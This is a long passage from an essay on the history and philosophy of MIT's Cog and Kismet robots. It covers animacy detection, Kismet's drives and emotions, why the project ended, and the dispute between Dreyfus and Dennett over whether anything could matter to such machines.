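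There is little evidence that pain was ever built into Cog. Adams and colleagues published a general control design for Cog and Kismet, the group's second robot, and the design's motivation system includes "basic drives (fatigue, pain, etc.)". Their diagram includes both finished components and ones still under development, so it does not show that either drive worked on Cog. Scassellati mentions that Bryan Adams used Cog to investigate a biochemical model of muscle fatigue. Scassellati also says that other work on the robot had dealt with touch, but his own system did not include it. When Marjanović later trained Cog to respond to a touch on its hand, the touch served as a cue for pointing rather than as something to avoid.

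### Telling people from things

Scassellati's thesis was the group's most systematic attempt to give Cog social abilities. He wanted Cog to have the beginnings of a "theory of mind", the ability to work out what people see, want and believe from what they do. He connected this with Dennett's intentional stance. Dennett had asked whether people could treat Cog as having beliefs and desires, and Scassellati was trying to get Cog to treat people that way. A robot that learns from people needs some ability of this kind. If a mother looks at a cup and says "cup" while her child is looking at a spoon, the child has to notice where she is looking or he will think "cup" means the spoon.

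Scassellati combined models from two psychologists, Alan Leslie and Simon Baron-Cohen. Leslie's model starts by distinguishing things that move themselves from things that other objects move. Cog's software picked out spots in the image that stood out, for example because of bright colour or movement, and joined the spots from successive frames into paths lasting a few seconds. Five simple programs, which Scassellati called experts, then judged whether each path came from something animate. Expert *a* gave a vote αₐ between −1 (inanimate) and +1 (animate), and a certainty ρₐ between 0 and 1. In the final version, the vote of the expert with the largest |αₐ × ρₐ| determined the classification.

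One expert classified anything that stayed still as inanimate. Another did the same for anything that moved in a straight line at a steady speed, and voted "animate" if the path curved a great deal. A third looked for objects that bounced off something, which it took to be inanimate. The fourth estimated an object's energy from its height and vertical speed in the image:

E = ½mv² + mgy

Here m is the object's mass, v its vertical speed, g the strength of gravity and y its height. A ball falling freely gains speed as it loses height, so its energy, E, stays roughly constant. A hand that rises from rest gains energy, so the expert voted that it was animate. The mass only scales the result, so the program did not need its value. The fifth expert counted how often an object's acceleration changed direction, and treated repeated changes as a sign that the object was animate.

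Scassellati tested the system on an office chair. When he pushed the chair and let it roll to a stop, the software classified it as inanimate. He then moved the same chair with a pole too thin for the robot to detect, and tried to imitate its earlier roll. The software usually classified the chair as animate, which was a reasonable mistake because a person was moving it.

For a more careful test, he recorded thirty short clips from Cog's attention system and reduced each to a single bright dot on a black background. Thirty-two adults rated the clips on a scale from animate to inanimate. They found this hard and were right about 73% of the time on average. The software was right on 23 of the 30 clips, or 77%, and agreed with most of the adults on 21. It made no mistakes with stationary objects, circular movements or straight lines, but it was wrong about every naturally swinging pendulum.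 A pendulum keeps reversing its acceleration, and none of the software's five experts treated regular repetition as a sign that something was inanimate. People did use that clue, sometimes wrongly. Most misjudged a clip of an object that an animate agent was moving up and down, and some said the motion was "too regular to be animate".

The software therefore extracted about as much information from movement alone as an average person did. The comparison left out nearly all the other cues people normally use, such as the shape of a hand or the string of a pendulum.

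The group used Baron-Cohen's model to add attention to other people. The software turned the narrow cameras towards a likely target, looked for skin colour and an oval outline, and compared the inside of the outline with a template of a face. It then located facial features to estimate which way the head was pointing. It treated this as the direction of the person's attention, and gave objects there more weight in Cog's own attention system. If a visitor turned to look at a toy, Cog would be more likely to look at it too. Head direction is only a rough guide to what somebody is looking at. Adams and colleagues reported that the group could detect faces and eyes in ordinary surroundings, but was still working on detecting eye contact.

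Cog could also copy movements. If someone waved, the software mapped the path of the hand onto Cog's arm, which moved back and forth. Cog copied only paths the software had classified as animate, and could use where the person was attending to choose among them. The neck had the joints needed to nod for yes and shake for no. Scassellati thought such movements were important because an instructor has to be able to tell what the robot is doing.

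The last part of the system was meant to detect simple intentions. The software could classify one thing's movement towards another as attraction, and movement away as repulsion. It applied these labels only to animate things, so a rolling ball did not count as wanting to reach the wall. Cog could respond to an apparent attraction by pointing or reaching. Classifying movement this way is a sensible first step towards recognising what people want, but the test is very easy to pass. Cog's own hand, moving towards a toy, might well have passed it, although the hand moved because a programmer had linked reaching to a certain kind of target.

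### Kismet's drives

The group did its main work on wants with Kismet, which had no arms or torso and began as a copy of Cog's head. Cynthia Breazeal, a member of the original Cog team, added a face that could show expressions. *Regulating Human-Robot Interaction using “emotions”, “drives” and facial expressions* (Breazeal 1998) first described Kismet's motivational system. At that point Kismet had movable ears and eyebrows, and Breazeal was about to add eyelids and a mouth.

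Breazeal modelled the robot's interactions with people on those between a baby and his mother. A baby can do little for himself, but he can cry and smile, and his mother responds. Breazeal cited experiments by the psychologist Kenneth Kaye that suggest the mother at first supplies all the meaning in these exchanges, because the baby does not yet know what his cries mean to her. Since she responds consistently, he gradually learns to use different cries to get different things. Breazeal hoped that a robot could learn in the same way to get people to satisfy its drives.

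A drive is an internal variable that a robot is programmed to keep within bounds by its behaviour. Breazeal built each drive, emotion and behaviour as a small unit that adds up its inputs:

x = Σⱼ wⱼiⱼ + b

The inputs iⱼ come from other units or from the senses, each weight wⱼ makes its input count for or against activity, and b is a fixed bias. When x passes a threshold, the unit becomes active and can pass some of its activation to the units connected to it. A drive also has an input that changes with time, so it builds up if nothing satisfies it, much as hunger does. The drive's value ranges from a large positive number, meaning too little stimulation, to a large negative one, meaning too much. Breazeal called the acceptable range between these extremes the homeostatic regime.

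The 1998 version had four drives:

| Drive | Where it drifts if left alone | The opposite extreme | What pulls it back from the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Lonely | Asocial | Playing with people |
| Stimulation | Bored | Confused | Playing with toys, or with its own voice |
| Security | Secure, because everything happens as expected | Insecure | Having its expectations violated |
| Fatigue | Exhausted | None described | Sleep |

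Breazeal wanted the security drive to keep the robot in situations that it mostly understood but could still learn from. The robot would therefore sometimes try to become less secure, which most animals do not do. A Georgia Tech summary of a 2003 paper by Breazeal lists drives only for people, toys and rest in Kismet. It leaves out the security drive, which had depended more directly than the others on the robot having learned what to expect.

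Kismet's drives affect its face through eight emotion units. A drive within its acceptable range strengthens emotions such as happiness or interest, while a drive outside that range strengthens anger, disgust or sadness. Each emotion has its own expression, and a stronger emotion moves the features faster and further. Emotions fade unless something keeps them going, and conflicting ones suppress each other, so Kismet does not look happy and sad at once.

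"Pain" in this system is a signal that an input is too strong, such as a light that blinds the camera. It increases anger and sadness, and the robot might also close its eyes or turn its ears away from a loud noise. The signal is closer to Dennett's elbow alarm than the springs in Cog's arms were, because it affects the state of the whole system. But Breazeal did not describe the robot learning to avoid what caused it.

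The same event could also have opposite effects at different times. A game made a rested Kismet look happy. When the fatigue drive was very high, the same game kept the robot from sleeping, and the drive began to strengthen anger instead. A person might describe the robot as tired and cranky. Dennett had said that the central system's response to a signal from Cog's membrane would determine whether the signal was a pain or a gentle touch. Kismet's drives worked similarly, but with games rather than injuries.

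### One cycle of loneliness

Suppose Kismet's social drive runs from −100 to +100, and anything between −30 and +30 is acceptable (these figures are invented). After Kismet has been alone for a while, the drive has risen to 50. The drive now passes a lot of activation to the behaviour of playing with people, but that behaviour cannot start without a person. The drive also strengthens a negative emotion, and Kismet begins to look sad.

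In a later version, the drive also changed where Kismet looked. Brooks (2002), in *Flesh and Machines*, explains that when loneliness was high, the visual system gave more weight to skin colour than to the bright colours of toys. Kismet's eyes were then more likely to jump to a face than to a ball. If loneliness kept growing, Kismet would not look at a toy even when nothing else was in view.

A visitor sees the sad expression and looks Kismet in the face. This activates the behaviour of playing with people, which lowers the drive for as long as it stays active. When the drive reaches 20, it is back within bounds and Kismet looks happy. Encouraged, the visitor moves her face very close to the camera and waves her arms. The drive keeps falling and passes −30. It no longer supports the behaviour, but her movements are strong enough to keep the behaviour going alone. Kismet now looks displeased.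 If she responds by leaning back, the stimulation drops and the drive gradually rises into the acceptable range again.

If she does not, the signs of distress get stronger and end in extreme anger. When a drive reaches its limit, Kismet goes to sleep. Sleep brings all four drives back within bounds, so the robot can recover without her help. Breazeal compared this to the disturbed sleep that babies sometimes fall into after extreme distress.

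Kismet's attention system is closer to Dreyfus's bettor than anything in Cog's arm programs. Kismet's loneliness makes faces stand out, just as the bettor's wish to win makes one line of the obituary column stand out. But Kismet's programmers had decided in advance that skin colour would stand for people. When lonely, Kismet might overlook a friendly visitor in a mask and gloves, and it could not discover that she would have relieved its loneliness just as well.

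Breazeal's 1998 experiments tested this machinery without the cameras. A person watched the robot's face and supplied its perceptions by moving sliders on a computer screen. Breazeal reported that the expressions let the person keep the drives within bounds, and she called the interaction an ongoing "dance" between human and robot. This is evidence that the drives, emotions and expressions worked together as designed. The experiments did not test whether an untrained visitor would have understood the face or chosen to respond.

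Brooks reports informally, without figures, that people the group brought in off the street made eye contact with Kismet and played with it in some of the ways people play with a dog. He also admits that people eventually got bored with Kismet, and that some began to treat it with disdain, as an object.

### Feeling bad about the switch

The switching-off test that Brooks had described to MIT News was based on Cog's effect on people. The best-known report of such an effect came from Sherry Turkle, a professor who studied how people relate to computers and had long been sceptical of claims about AI. Brooks quotes the account from her book *Life on the Screen*.

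Turkle visited the laboratory in the early days of the project. Cog's head turned to follow her soon after she came in, and she was embarrassed that this made her happy. She caught herself competing with another visitor for the robot's attention, and at one point felt sure that its eyes had met hers. She had always been careful to put mental quotation marks around Brooks's word "creatures", but now they had disappeared. She wrote that she "had behaved as though in the presence of another being", although she remained sceptical about the research.

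Brooks said that Cog and Kismet had an "aliveness" that affected even people who knew the code. Students often worked with Kismet moving about in the background. Now and then somebody restarted its visual system from another room, and Kismet rolled its eyes as far as they would go right, left, up and down to calibrate them. The students knew exactly what the robot was doing, but they usually found this unsettling because something that had seemed alive had suddenly stopped seeming so. Their unease was a weaker reaction than feeling bad about switching the robot off.

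Another of Brooks's stories shows why such reactions are weak evidence about the robot. His company iRobot was developing a talking doll, and staff took turns looking after the prototypes. One day a doll on the desk of Jim Lynch, who had designed its electronics, began to ask for its bottle and then to cry. Lynch fetched a bottle and was hurrying back when he realised what he was doing. He could have switched the doll off, and Brooks says that everyone at the company regarded its emotions as fake.

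A person's reaction to a robot is evidence that something matters to the robot only if people are more likely to react that way when something does matter to it than when nothing does. Lynch's reaction is not evidence of this kind if his colleagues were right about the doll. Turkle reacted to a head that turned to follow her, and a simple tracking program can make a head do this whether or not the robot cares who is in the room.

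Brooks similarly remarked that people readily see fear in a trapped mouse, which quivers, breathes hard and looks around for a way out, but hardly any in a cockroach running from a shoe. A cockroach cannot turn its eyes and does not visibly breathe, so it lacks the signs people look for, whatever is going on inside it. Kismet's builders supplied such signs directly by giving it large, moving eyes and a face designed to be easy to read.

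A defender of the intentional stance can accept all this, because the stance is a method of prediction that does not depend on a feeling of company. Such a defender would care less about Turkle's shock than about whether she could still predict the robot by treating it as having desires. With Kismet she could have, to some extent. Someone who knew nothing about weights and thresholds could predict that Kismet would prefer a face to a toy after being left alone, and would look displeased if crowded. On Dennett's view, to have a desire is to be predictable in this way.

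The defender could also explain why visitors grew bored with Kismet. The visitors had presumably discovered that a few desires accounted for nearly everything it did, whereas people take longer to run out of things to learn about a dog. On Dennett's view, Kismet's desires could still be real, but they would be very few and very simple. A critic would reply that one can predict Kismet's behavior just as well from three or four rising and falling numbers, so talk of desire is only a convenience. Dennett would deny that the two descriptions compete, since such a number might be a desire if it played the right part in a rich enough system. He and the critic would still disagree about how rich the system has to be.

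### Whether company mattered to Kismet

Dennett had required a robot to have non-arbitrary preferences and to be largely responsible for its own welfare, and had said that such a robot could be bothered or pleased. Kismet could fairly be described as bothered or pleased. Its drives competed for control of its face, and they changed what it looked at and how it responded to the same game. They were also not chosen at random, since Breazeal set their acceptable ranges so that Kismet would seek situations that were neither dull nor overwhelming, in which a robot could learn. Babies arguably do the same when they turn away from too much noise.

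The system Breazeal tested in 1998 left out the learning. Kismet's drives kept it in good conditions for learning, which it could not yet do, and sleep, which was meant to consolidate what it had learned, had nothing to consolidate. Without learning, it is hard to say what Kismet lost by being lonely. Loneliness made it look less cheerful, but did not wear out its parts faster or make it worse at anything else. Sleep also removed the loneliness without any company. An animal that could get rid of its hunger by sleeping would soon starve because it would still need food, whereas Kismet's loneliness reflected only the level of the drive itself.

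Brooks also noted that his humanoids got their power from a wall socket, so they did not have to find, store or conserve energy, or do anything else that people do every few seconds or hours to stay alive. Robots could be built with such needs, however. *A Habit System for an Interactive Robot* (Hsiao and Roy, 2005) describes a machine at the MIT Media Lab whose drives were connected to its body, and which balanced its physical needs against interaction with people.

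Human loneliness can matter without harming the body, as a defender of Kismet might point out. But a lonely person also has friends she misses and plans she cannot carry out alone, so her loneliness can be about something even if she is perfectly healthy. Kismet's social drive responded to the detection of a face, so a photograph that fooled the detector might have satisfied it. This does not settle the question either, since people enjoy artificial sweeteners that fool their taste for sugar.

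Like Dennett, Brooks thought that people are machines, so he saw no reason in principle why a machine could not have emotions. He asked whether a robot's emotions might be like an aeroplane's flight, which nobody calls simulated merely because aeroplanes do not flap their wings. But he reported that the robots he had actually built did not fool people for long, and that people "treat our robots more like dust mites than like dogs or people". An aeroplane really flies because it stays up. By the same standard, a real drive would keep the robot out of trouble it would otherwise be in, and Kismet's social drive had no such trouble to prevent. Cog's motors could overheat and its elbows could hit the table, but the group had put its working drives into Kismet, which had no arms.

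## Why the project stopped, and what Dreyfus and Dennett made of it

Cog's development is usually said to have ended in 2003, but the group kept using the robot for some months after that. Emily Corbato photographed Cog on 3 October 2003 in "the Cog room" at MIT, along with two racks of computers, according to the Computer History Museum's catalogue entry, *Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Lab (CSAIL)* (2003). In *Natural Tasking of Robots Based on Human Interaction Cues*, a final report to the US military research agency DARPA, Brooks (2005) lists Cog among seven platforms that his group worked on between July 2003 and July 2004. During that year a doctoral student, Artur Arsenio, had people teach Cog about objects by waving the objects in front of it. He also tuned the oscillators in its arms so that it could play a drum or a tambourine.

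Cog later went to the MIT Museum, where Kismet had arrived in April 2003 (MIT News, *Kismet lands at MIT Museum*, 2003). It is unclear when Cog moved, but Dreyfus wrote in 2007 that it was already in a museum, and complained in a note that nobody could have learned this from the project's web page. The group's site at the MIT AI Lab now has a notice that its pages are out of date, and it still lists Cog separately from the "Retired Robots".

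### Possible causes

There is no known official explanation of why the group stopped working on Cog. In his final report, Brooks reviews the results year by year but gives no reason for the robot's retirement. Several things changed at about the same time, and any of them could have contributed.

One factor was money. The DARPA contract ran from 1999 to 2004, ending in the same year as the last recorded work on Cog. Its purpose also differed from that of the 1993 memo. Brooks had promised robots that soldiers could instruct as naturally as they instruct one another, and in one of his scenarios a soldier showed a robot how to open the fuel tank of an unfamiliar enemy vehicle. Cog could help with the research, but it was on a fixed steel base and could not travel to a vehicle. A reasonable guess is that robots that could move about suited the agency's interests better, though nobody on the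 team is on record as saying so.

Brooks also had less time. He became director of the AI Laboratory in 1997 and led its merger with MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science in 2003, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brooks, Rodney oral history*. In 1990 he had co-founded the company that became iRobot. He wrote on the project's staff page, the MIT AI Lab's *People Working on Cog*, that he had done his own research when he was "less bureaucratically involved" and now cheered on his students. These duties are at most a partial explanation for the project's end, because much of the best work on Cog came after 1997, including Williamson's thesis on the arms and the experiments in which the robot learned how toys roll. Brooks started his next robotics company in 2008 and left MIT in 2010, both too late to have affected the project.

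Newer robots are a more convincing part of the explanation. Cardea, which stood on a Segway base, could travel along an office corridor, find a partly closed door and push it open. Mertz was a head that the group wanted to run for days at a time without supervision. Domo had two arms, two four-jointed hands and force sensors in most of its joints. Brooks describes how Domo's design guarded against broken gears, overheated motors and snapped cables. Engineers seldom guard so carefully against faults they have never met, which suggests that earlier robots had them, although Brooks does not name Cog. When Brooks stepped down as head of the merged laboratory and returned to research, joking about "a scientific mid-life crisis", Xconomy's *Brooks Steps Down as CSAIL Head, Dives Back into Science* included a photograph of him with Domo.

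Brooks and Stein had planned from the start to replace Cog. In 1993 they expected to discard the first humanoid's hardware within months and keep its software. Some of the software did survive in a shared library, which by 2004 ran on Cog and five of the newer platforms. But the library handled vision, motor control and communication between programs. Dennett had hoped that a second robot could start with what the first had learned, and Brooks does not mention anyone copying Cog's learning into its successors.

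### Dreyfus's verdict and Dennett's reply

Dreyfus discussed Cog in his 2007 paper on why attempts at a Heideggerian AI had failed. He approved of Brooks's modest decision to begin with insects, but was surprised that Brooks and Dennett then leapt ahead to a humanoid. He wrote that Cog "failed to achieve any of its goals". He knew of no published account in which Dennett or anyone else on the project had examined which mistaken assumptions led to the failure, and he called their optimism absurd.

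The only source for Dennett's response is Dreyfus's paper. In a personal communication, Dennett blamed a lack of graduate students and claimed, "Progress was being made on all the goals ..." Dreyfus replied that if there had been real progress, the students would not have left, or others would have carried on. This is too little to judge Dennett by, since we have only one sentence and a paraphrase from his side, both chosen by an opponent.

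Dreyfus's charge of silence is a little unfair. Marjanović had admitted in his 2003 thesis that the project's grandest goals had come to nothing. Bryson's recollections appeared in April 2006, a year before Dreyfus's paper, but Dreyfus first gave the paper as a talk in 2006 and may have written the charge before he could have read them.

Bryson identifies a mistaken assumption. The team had hoped to find simple mechanisms that would make many separate modules work together. Their model was the fovea of the eye, which gives one small area detailed attention without the brain having to organise it. But most of the brain has at least as many connections running towards the sensory systems as away from them. Bryson concludes that perception is very hard and takes a great deal of stored knowledge, for which Brooks's original architecture had almost no room. Dreyfus would have drawn a different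 lesson, because he thought that experience changes how things look to us rather than adding to a store of knowledge. Bryson was formally on the project only until 1995, so her account is first-hand for its early assumptions but not for its end.

She also found it slightly embarrassing to be asked to write about Dennett and Cog, because the project had never come close to testing his ideas. She mentions no attempt at the comparison that Brooks and Stein had proposed. The end of Cog therefore deprived Dennett of a possible test of the multiple drafts model, but it is not evidence against the model.

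The team's optimism varied with the audience. "We're building a human being," Brooks told Jackson in *Rodney Brooks is trying to build a human*. In 1998 he admitted to MIT News that a robot like Commander Data "probably won't happen in my lifetime". Bryson recalls that everyone knew there was a large chance of failure. Phil Husbands, a roboticist at Sussex who was not on the team, told Jackson that researchers were bound to learn a lot from Cog even if it failed. Dreyfus's word "absurd" fits the chart in the 1993 memo, which scheduled multiple drafts by 1996, much better than it fits these remarks.

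### The five abilities Dennett listed

Dreyfus quotes Dennett's 1994 predictions about what Cog would be able to do. The table compares them with what Brooks and his students later reported.

| Ability listed in 1994 | Result | What the group got working |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Partly achieved, nearly all of it on Kismet | Kismet took turns making sounds with people and could tell praise from scolding by tone of voice. Cog could attach names that people supplied to objects it recognised. |
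| Eye-guided handling of objects | Partly achieved | Cog pointed at, poked and tapped things it saw, and could grasp in a basic way. It could not learn a household task such as making pancakes. |
| Self-protection | Partly achieved | The arms yielded when they hit something, and a simulated pain signal taught the torso to avoid extreme positions. |
| Self-regulation | Partly achieved | Simulated muscles grew tired, which changed how Cog moved. The working social drives were on Kismet. |
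| Self-exploration | Achieved in a simple form | Cog learned to pick out its own arm in the camera image and explored how far its torso could move. |

The pain signal matters most to the dispute, since Brooks had failed to interest any student in such a system when the project began. In 2001–02 the group had Cog's torso make reflex movements towards the limits of its joints. The pain signal altered the reflex as a joint approached its limit, and the torso then mostly stayed in balanced positions that would not damage it. Like the elbow alarm Dennett had described, this made the robot learn to avoid harm. But it protected only the torso, and Brooks does not describe any way for Cog to accept a little strain in order to reach something.

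The following year the group used the simulated fatigue in a similar way. When a virtual muscle tired, Cog performed differently, and the fatigue also counted against the movement that had caused it, which steered the robot towards less tiring movements. Bryan Adams had written on the MIT AI Lab's staff page that he wanted his work on energy use to provide experiences missing from robots, "such as tiredness, fatigue, and soreness". The signals certainly had some of the effects that tiredness has in people. Functionalists and their critics disagree about whether such signals amount to an experience, and building them did not settle the question.

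Self-exploration was the clearest success. A robot's arm is hard to distinguish from a visitor's in a camera image. Cog found its own arm by moving it and comparing the motion in the image with the signals from its joints. The software attributed movement that matched the signals to the arm and ignored the rest.

These results call for some caution, because Brooks was reporting to the agency that had funded the work and gives few error rates. He says the software that told living things from lifeless ones was more than 85% accurate on recorded data. Scassellati's thesis gives 77%. The two figures may come from different versions of the software or different clips, but the difference is a reason not to read every item in the report as a finished ability.

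Even with that discount, Dennett's claim that there was progress on all the goals holds up for these five. Dreyfus is also right, in the sense that none of Cog's abilities came near those of a two-year-old, which was roughly the level planned. A two-year-old talks, feeds herself and decides for herself what to play with. Scassellati (2017), in *MIT Cog*, suggests that the project's most substantial effect was perhaps to revive interest in social and cognitive skills, which led to the present fields of social robotics and human-robot interaction. He helped build Cog and has made his own career in that area, so he is hardly neutral, but such an influence is compatible with everything Dreyfus says about the robot.

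### Whether the departing students prove anything

Brooks names seven students who completed doctorates with support from the DARPA contract. Breazeal had joined the MIT faculty, Scassellati was teaching at Yale, and Fitzpatrick was a lecturer at MIT. Williamson, Marjanović and Arsenio had gone to companies, and Charles Kemp had stayed at MIT as a researcher. Giorgio Metta, a former postdoctoral researcher, was a lecturer in Genoa. Doctoral students leave a laboratory when they finish, including when their experiments have worked, so these departures are no sign that the work was failing, and Dreyfus's inference would be stronger if the students had given up halfway.

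His other suggestion, that somebody would have continued, is a better test. Brooks lists six students who were still working towards doctorates, and the group was still building humanoid robots. Aaron Edsinger, who had earlier designed a face for Cog, was building Domo, and Lijin Aryananda was working on Mertz. But Brooks's descriptions of the new machines are about doors, grasping, safety and reliability. He does not present any of them as an infant that will grow up among people and learn to talk, the idea that had made Cog philosophically interesting. No one seems to have taken over that original plan. This supports Dreyfus's view, although a change of funder or a wish to finish a thesis could also explain it.

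Dennett's explanation has a weakness too. He mentions only a shortage of people, but the project may also have lacked an idea. Brooks listed fifteen students and postdoctoral researchers, and in the final year the group divided its effort among seven platforms, so the shortage of people for Cog was partly the group's own choice. More students might have added two-handed grasping or an alarm in each elbow. They would not obviously have solved the problem that Brooks and his colleagues recognised in 1998, of how parts with conflicting goals could act as one agent, because each new student would have brought another part to fit in.

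### The monkey and the moon

Dreyfus thought Dennett's reply itself contained the mistake. He argued that Dennett could count Cog's results as progress only by assuming that human intelligence lies on a continuum with insect intelligence, so that each addition to an insect-like robot brings it a little closer to a person. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher, had called this kind of reasoning the first-step fallacy, in which people treat an early success as a step on a continuous path to the final goal. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards flying to the moon.

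The monkey does get closer to the moon, but its mistake is to rely on a method that stops working at the top of the tree. The comparison fits Cog if the methods that produced its first abilities could not have gone on to produce harder ones, and a list of achievements cannot show whether they could.

There is some evidence that Cog's abilities could build on one another. Its software for pointing reused what the robot had learned about looking. To make Cog poke an object, the group combined its programs for attention, tracking and finding the arm, and coordinated 14 joints of the head, torso and arm. Poking an object revealed its edges, which allowed Cog to recognise it later. Cog could then follow familiar objects to learn about an activity such as sorting, and use the activity to learn about new objects. Brooks called this "a virtuous cycle of perception". It is a better record than the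 monkey's, since each ability made the next one possible.

But all these abilities concern finding, moving and recognising things. None of them led towards a robot that could decide whether sorting was worth doing. If making that decision requires a different method, Cog could have become very good at handling objects without getting any closer to it.

Dennett could have appealed to evolution. People descend from much simpler animals through a long series of small changes, so a continuous path from simple minds to human ones must exist. This is a good reply to anyone who claims the gap between them is unbridgeable, but it does not show that Cog was on the path. Insects evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while a few engineers built Allen, the robot that scurried away from people, to copy one or two things that insects do.

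Dreyfus agrees with Brooks, and with the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that human intelligence rests on a more basic kind of coping that people share with animals. But he thinks Brooks's robots lack even an animal's coping, so adding to them is the wrong way to reach a rabbit's intelligence, let alone a person's. This position is stronger than the joke about the monkey suggests, and it does not depend on what happened to Cog.

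### Brooks's doubts of 1997

Dreyfus contrasts Dennett's confidence with what he calls a sober comment by Brooks. In his paper "From earwigs to humans", Brooks wondered whether the interaction between the parts of biological systems might have some necessary feature that artificial systems completely lacked. "Perhaps at this point we simply do not get it," he wrote. He thought a fundamental change in thinking might be needed before anyone could build systems as intelligent, emotionally responsive, stable and robust as living ones.

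Brooks's comments date from 1997, while Cog was running, and the group worked on the robot for about seven more years. A reader of Dreyfus's paper could easily take them for a verdict on the finished project, but Brooks was describing a possibility and introduced each part of it with "perhaps". His doubts still count in the team's favour, because he publicly raised the question that Dreyfus accused everyone of avoiding before he knew how the project would turn out.

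These doubts also differ from Dreyfus's. Brooks was asking what living things have that machines lack, and he might have asked it as readily about his robot insects as about Cog. On the staff page, he wrote that his "burning question" was what lets matter "transcend itself to become living". Brooks did not know what machines were missing, while Dreyfus believed that he knew, at least in outline, and that Merleau-Ponty had described it decades earlier.

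### Fixed features and changing significance

Dreyfus's basic complaint about Cog, as about the insects, was that the robots respond only to fixed features, while what a thing means to a person or an animal keeps changing. In his classroom example, a teacher ignores nearly everything in the room. If it gets too warm, she feels drawn to open the windows. She attends to chalk marks on the board but ignores those on the desks. It never occurs to her to check whether writing "open windows" on the board has affected the windows. Like the bettor, she does not have to sort through the facts, because, Dreyfus argues, experience has changed how the room looks to her.

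Merleau-Ponty called this feedback between a person and the world she perceives the "intentional arc". As someone new to a city learns her way around, the streets come to look different to her. When her response to a situation fails, she learns to make finer distinctions, which lead to finer responses.

Dreyfus had a similar complaint about Pengi, a program by Phil Agre and David Chapman that played a video game in which the characters kick blocks of ice at one another. Agre had deliberately drawn on Heidegger, and had the program respond to a block's current role, whichever block it was. But the programmers had fixed the possible roles beforehand and a rule determined each response, so the program learned nothing. Dreyfus was glad that Agre had never claimed to be making progress towards building a human being.

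Dreyfus's complaint that Brooks had put off learning as a concern for the future was true of the insects, but it is out of date as a description of Cog. By 2003 Cog had learned to aim its eyes, find its arm and predict how a toy car rolls. The objection has to be restated to apply to such a robot. Cog learned about features that its programmers had already marked as relevant, such as the angle between an object's long axis and its path. It could learn the values of those features, but nothing it learned could make another feature start to count. If a visitor had put a wet cloth on the table so that the car no longer rolled, Cog would have recorded odd results for the car and had no way to find out that the cloth was the reason.

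### Freeman's rabbits

To show that a physical system could do better, Dreyfus turned to Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who had recorded brain activity in alert, moving rabbits, much of it in the olfactory bulb, which receives signals from the nose. In Freeman's model, a hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds food. Connections between neurons that were active together then grow stronger, and the more the food satisfied the rabbit's need, the stronger they become.

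The next time the rabbit is hungry and smells something similar, the whole bulb becomes active and settles into a characteristic pattern. Freeman compared this to a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever it starts. The pattern is an "attractor", and all the starting states that lead to it form its "basin". A rabbit that has learned several smells has several basins, which Freeman collectively called an attractor landscape.

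Two of Freeman's findings mattered to Dreyfus. The first was that the patterns corresponded to what a smell meant to the rabbit and did not depend directly on the chemical in its nose. So the smell of a carrot prepares the rabbit to eat without its brain first having to identify a carrot and look up what carrots are for. The second was that when the rabbit learned a new smell, the patterns for all the other smells shifted too. Cog, by contrast, kept a separate tally for each toy, so poking a ball a hundred times did not change its tally for the car.

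In the model, the rabbit can also change its response, because the landscape of attractors collapses and forms again with every sniff. If the rabbit cannot eat the carrot on the spot, its sense of approaching reward drops, and its brain switches to another attractor, which might lead it to drag the carrot away. Dreyfus thought the frame problem would not arise for an animal with such a brain, because it would never have to search its knowledge for what is relevant.

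This is an ambitious conclusion to draw from research on how rabbits recognise smells. Freeman did not claim to know in detail how the strengthened connections produce an attractor, and Dreyfus said that time would tell whether the model was right. In a note, Dreyfus proposed adding a form of reinforcement learning to explain how the rabbit learns the movements for reaching and eating the carrot. The hardest case is still the bettor at the racetrack. Almost anything could be relevant to a race, including a horse's allergy to goldenrod. Dreyfus had once thought that people's ability to notice such things seemed magical, but he wrote that with Freeman's help it no longer seemed a mystery. But the rabbit recognises smells it has met before in similar states of need, while the bettor may never have come across an allergic horse. Dreyfus does not explain how a landscape shaped by past races would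 make the goldenrod stand out.

Freeman had programmed his model on a computer, and Dreyfus did not object to this in principle. He said that such a program, if it worked, could be a step towards a genuinely Heideggerian AI. So by 2007 his case against Cog, unlike Haugeland's, did not depend on its being a machine or running software. Haugeland denied that any computational machine could take responsibility for what it valued.

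### The needs that both men wanted

Dreyfus argued that a model of the brain would still not be enough. What satisfies the rabbit shapes its landscape, and a program with no needs would have nothing to shape its landscape. For things to matter to a machine as they do to people, its builders would have to model a human body and how it moves, human needs and wants, pleasure and pain, and a cultural upbringing. Dreyfus thought there was no chance of building such detailed models.

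Dennett's 1994 plan for Cog contains nearly everything on this list. Cog was to have a human-shaped body that moved at human speed, likes and dislikes, alarms that worked as pains, and an infancy among people from whom it could pick up a culture. Dreyfus and Dennett agreed on most of what a machine would need before it could act intelligently among people, and that GOFAI had left it out. They also agreed, more or less, about simulation. Dreyfus asked for a *model* of a body inside the program, and Dennett had preferred a real robot only because he expected it to reveal problems that a simulation would hide.

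Dennett and Dreyfus differed over how close the copy must be. Dennett was content to begin with crude, "cartoon" pleasures and pains and improve them. Dreyfus wanted a detailed match, because a machine with different needs would find different things significant and would make mistakes in a human world. Such a match is plausibly necessary for a machine that has to understand birthday parties, but much less plausibly for anything to matter to a machine at all. Rabbits do not have our cultural background, and Dreyfus says in another note that he is setting aside uniquely human meaning to concentrate on the significance that people share with animals. By his own account, then, a machine with a rabbit's needs and a brain like the one Freeman described could find things significant in the way a rabbit does. His closing demand is a reason to doubt that anyone will build a human-like intelligence,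 but it does not count against Dennett's more modest claim about clams and houseflies.

Needs also played different roles in the rabbit and in Cog. Hunger affects which smells the rabbit seeks, how much it learns from them and what it is ready to do next, and each lesson changes how it responds to everything else. The simulated pain in Cog's torso changed only one reflex. After learning, the robot leaned less far, but the pain did not change how it looked at a toy just out of reach or at the visitor who kept putting it there.

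## Later arguments about robots with needs, 2003 to 2026

A rabbit that never reaches food eventually starves. If Cog's pain signal had failed, the robot might have strained its torso, but it would have continued to exist. In 2003 Ezequiel Di Paolo, then at the University of Sussex, argued that something like this difference explains why robots do not care what they do. He belongs to the enactivist school of cognitive science, which holds that mind grows out of the way living things keep themselves alive. Its founding book, *The Embodied Mind* (1991) by Varela, Thompson and Rosch, had praised Brooks's insect-like robots as an example of enactive AI, but later enactivists mostly rejected that view.

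### Why a living thing has something to lose

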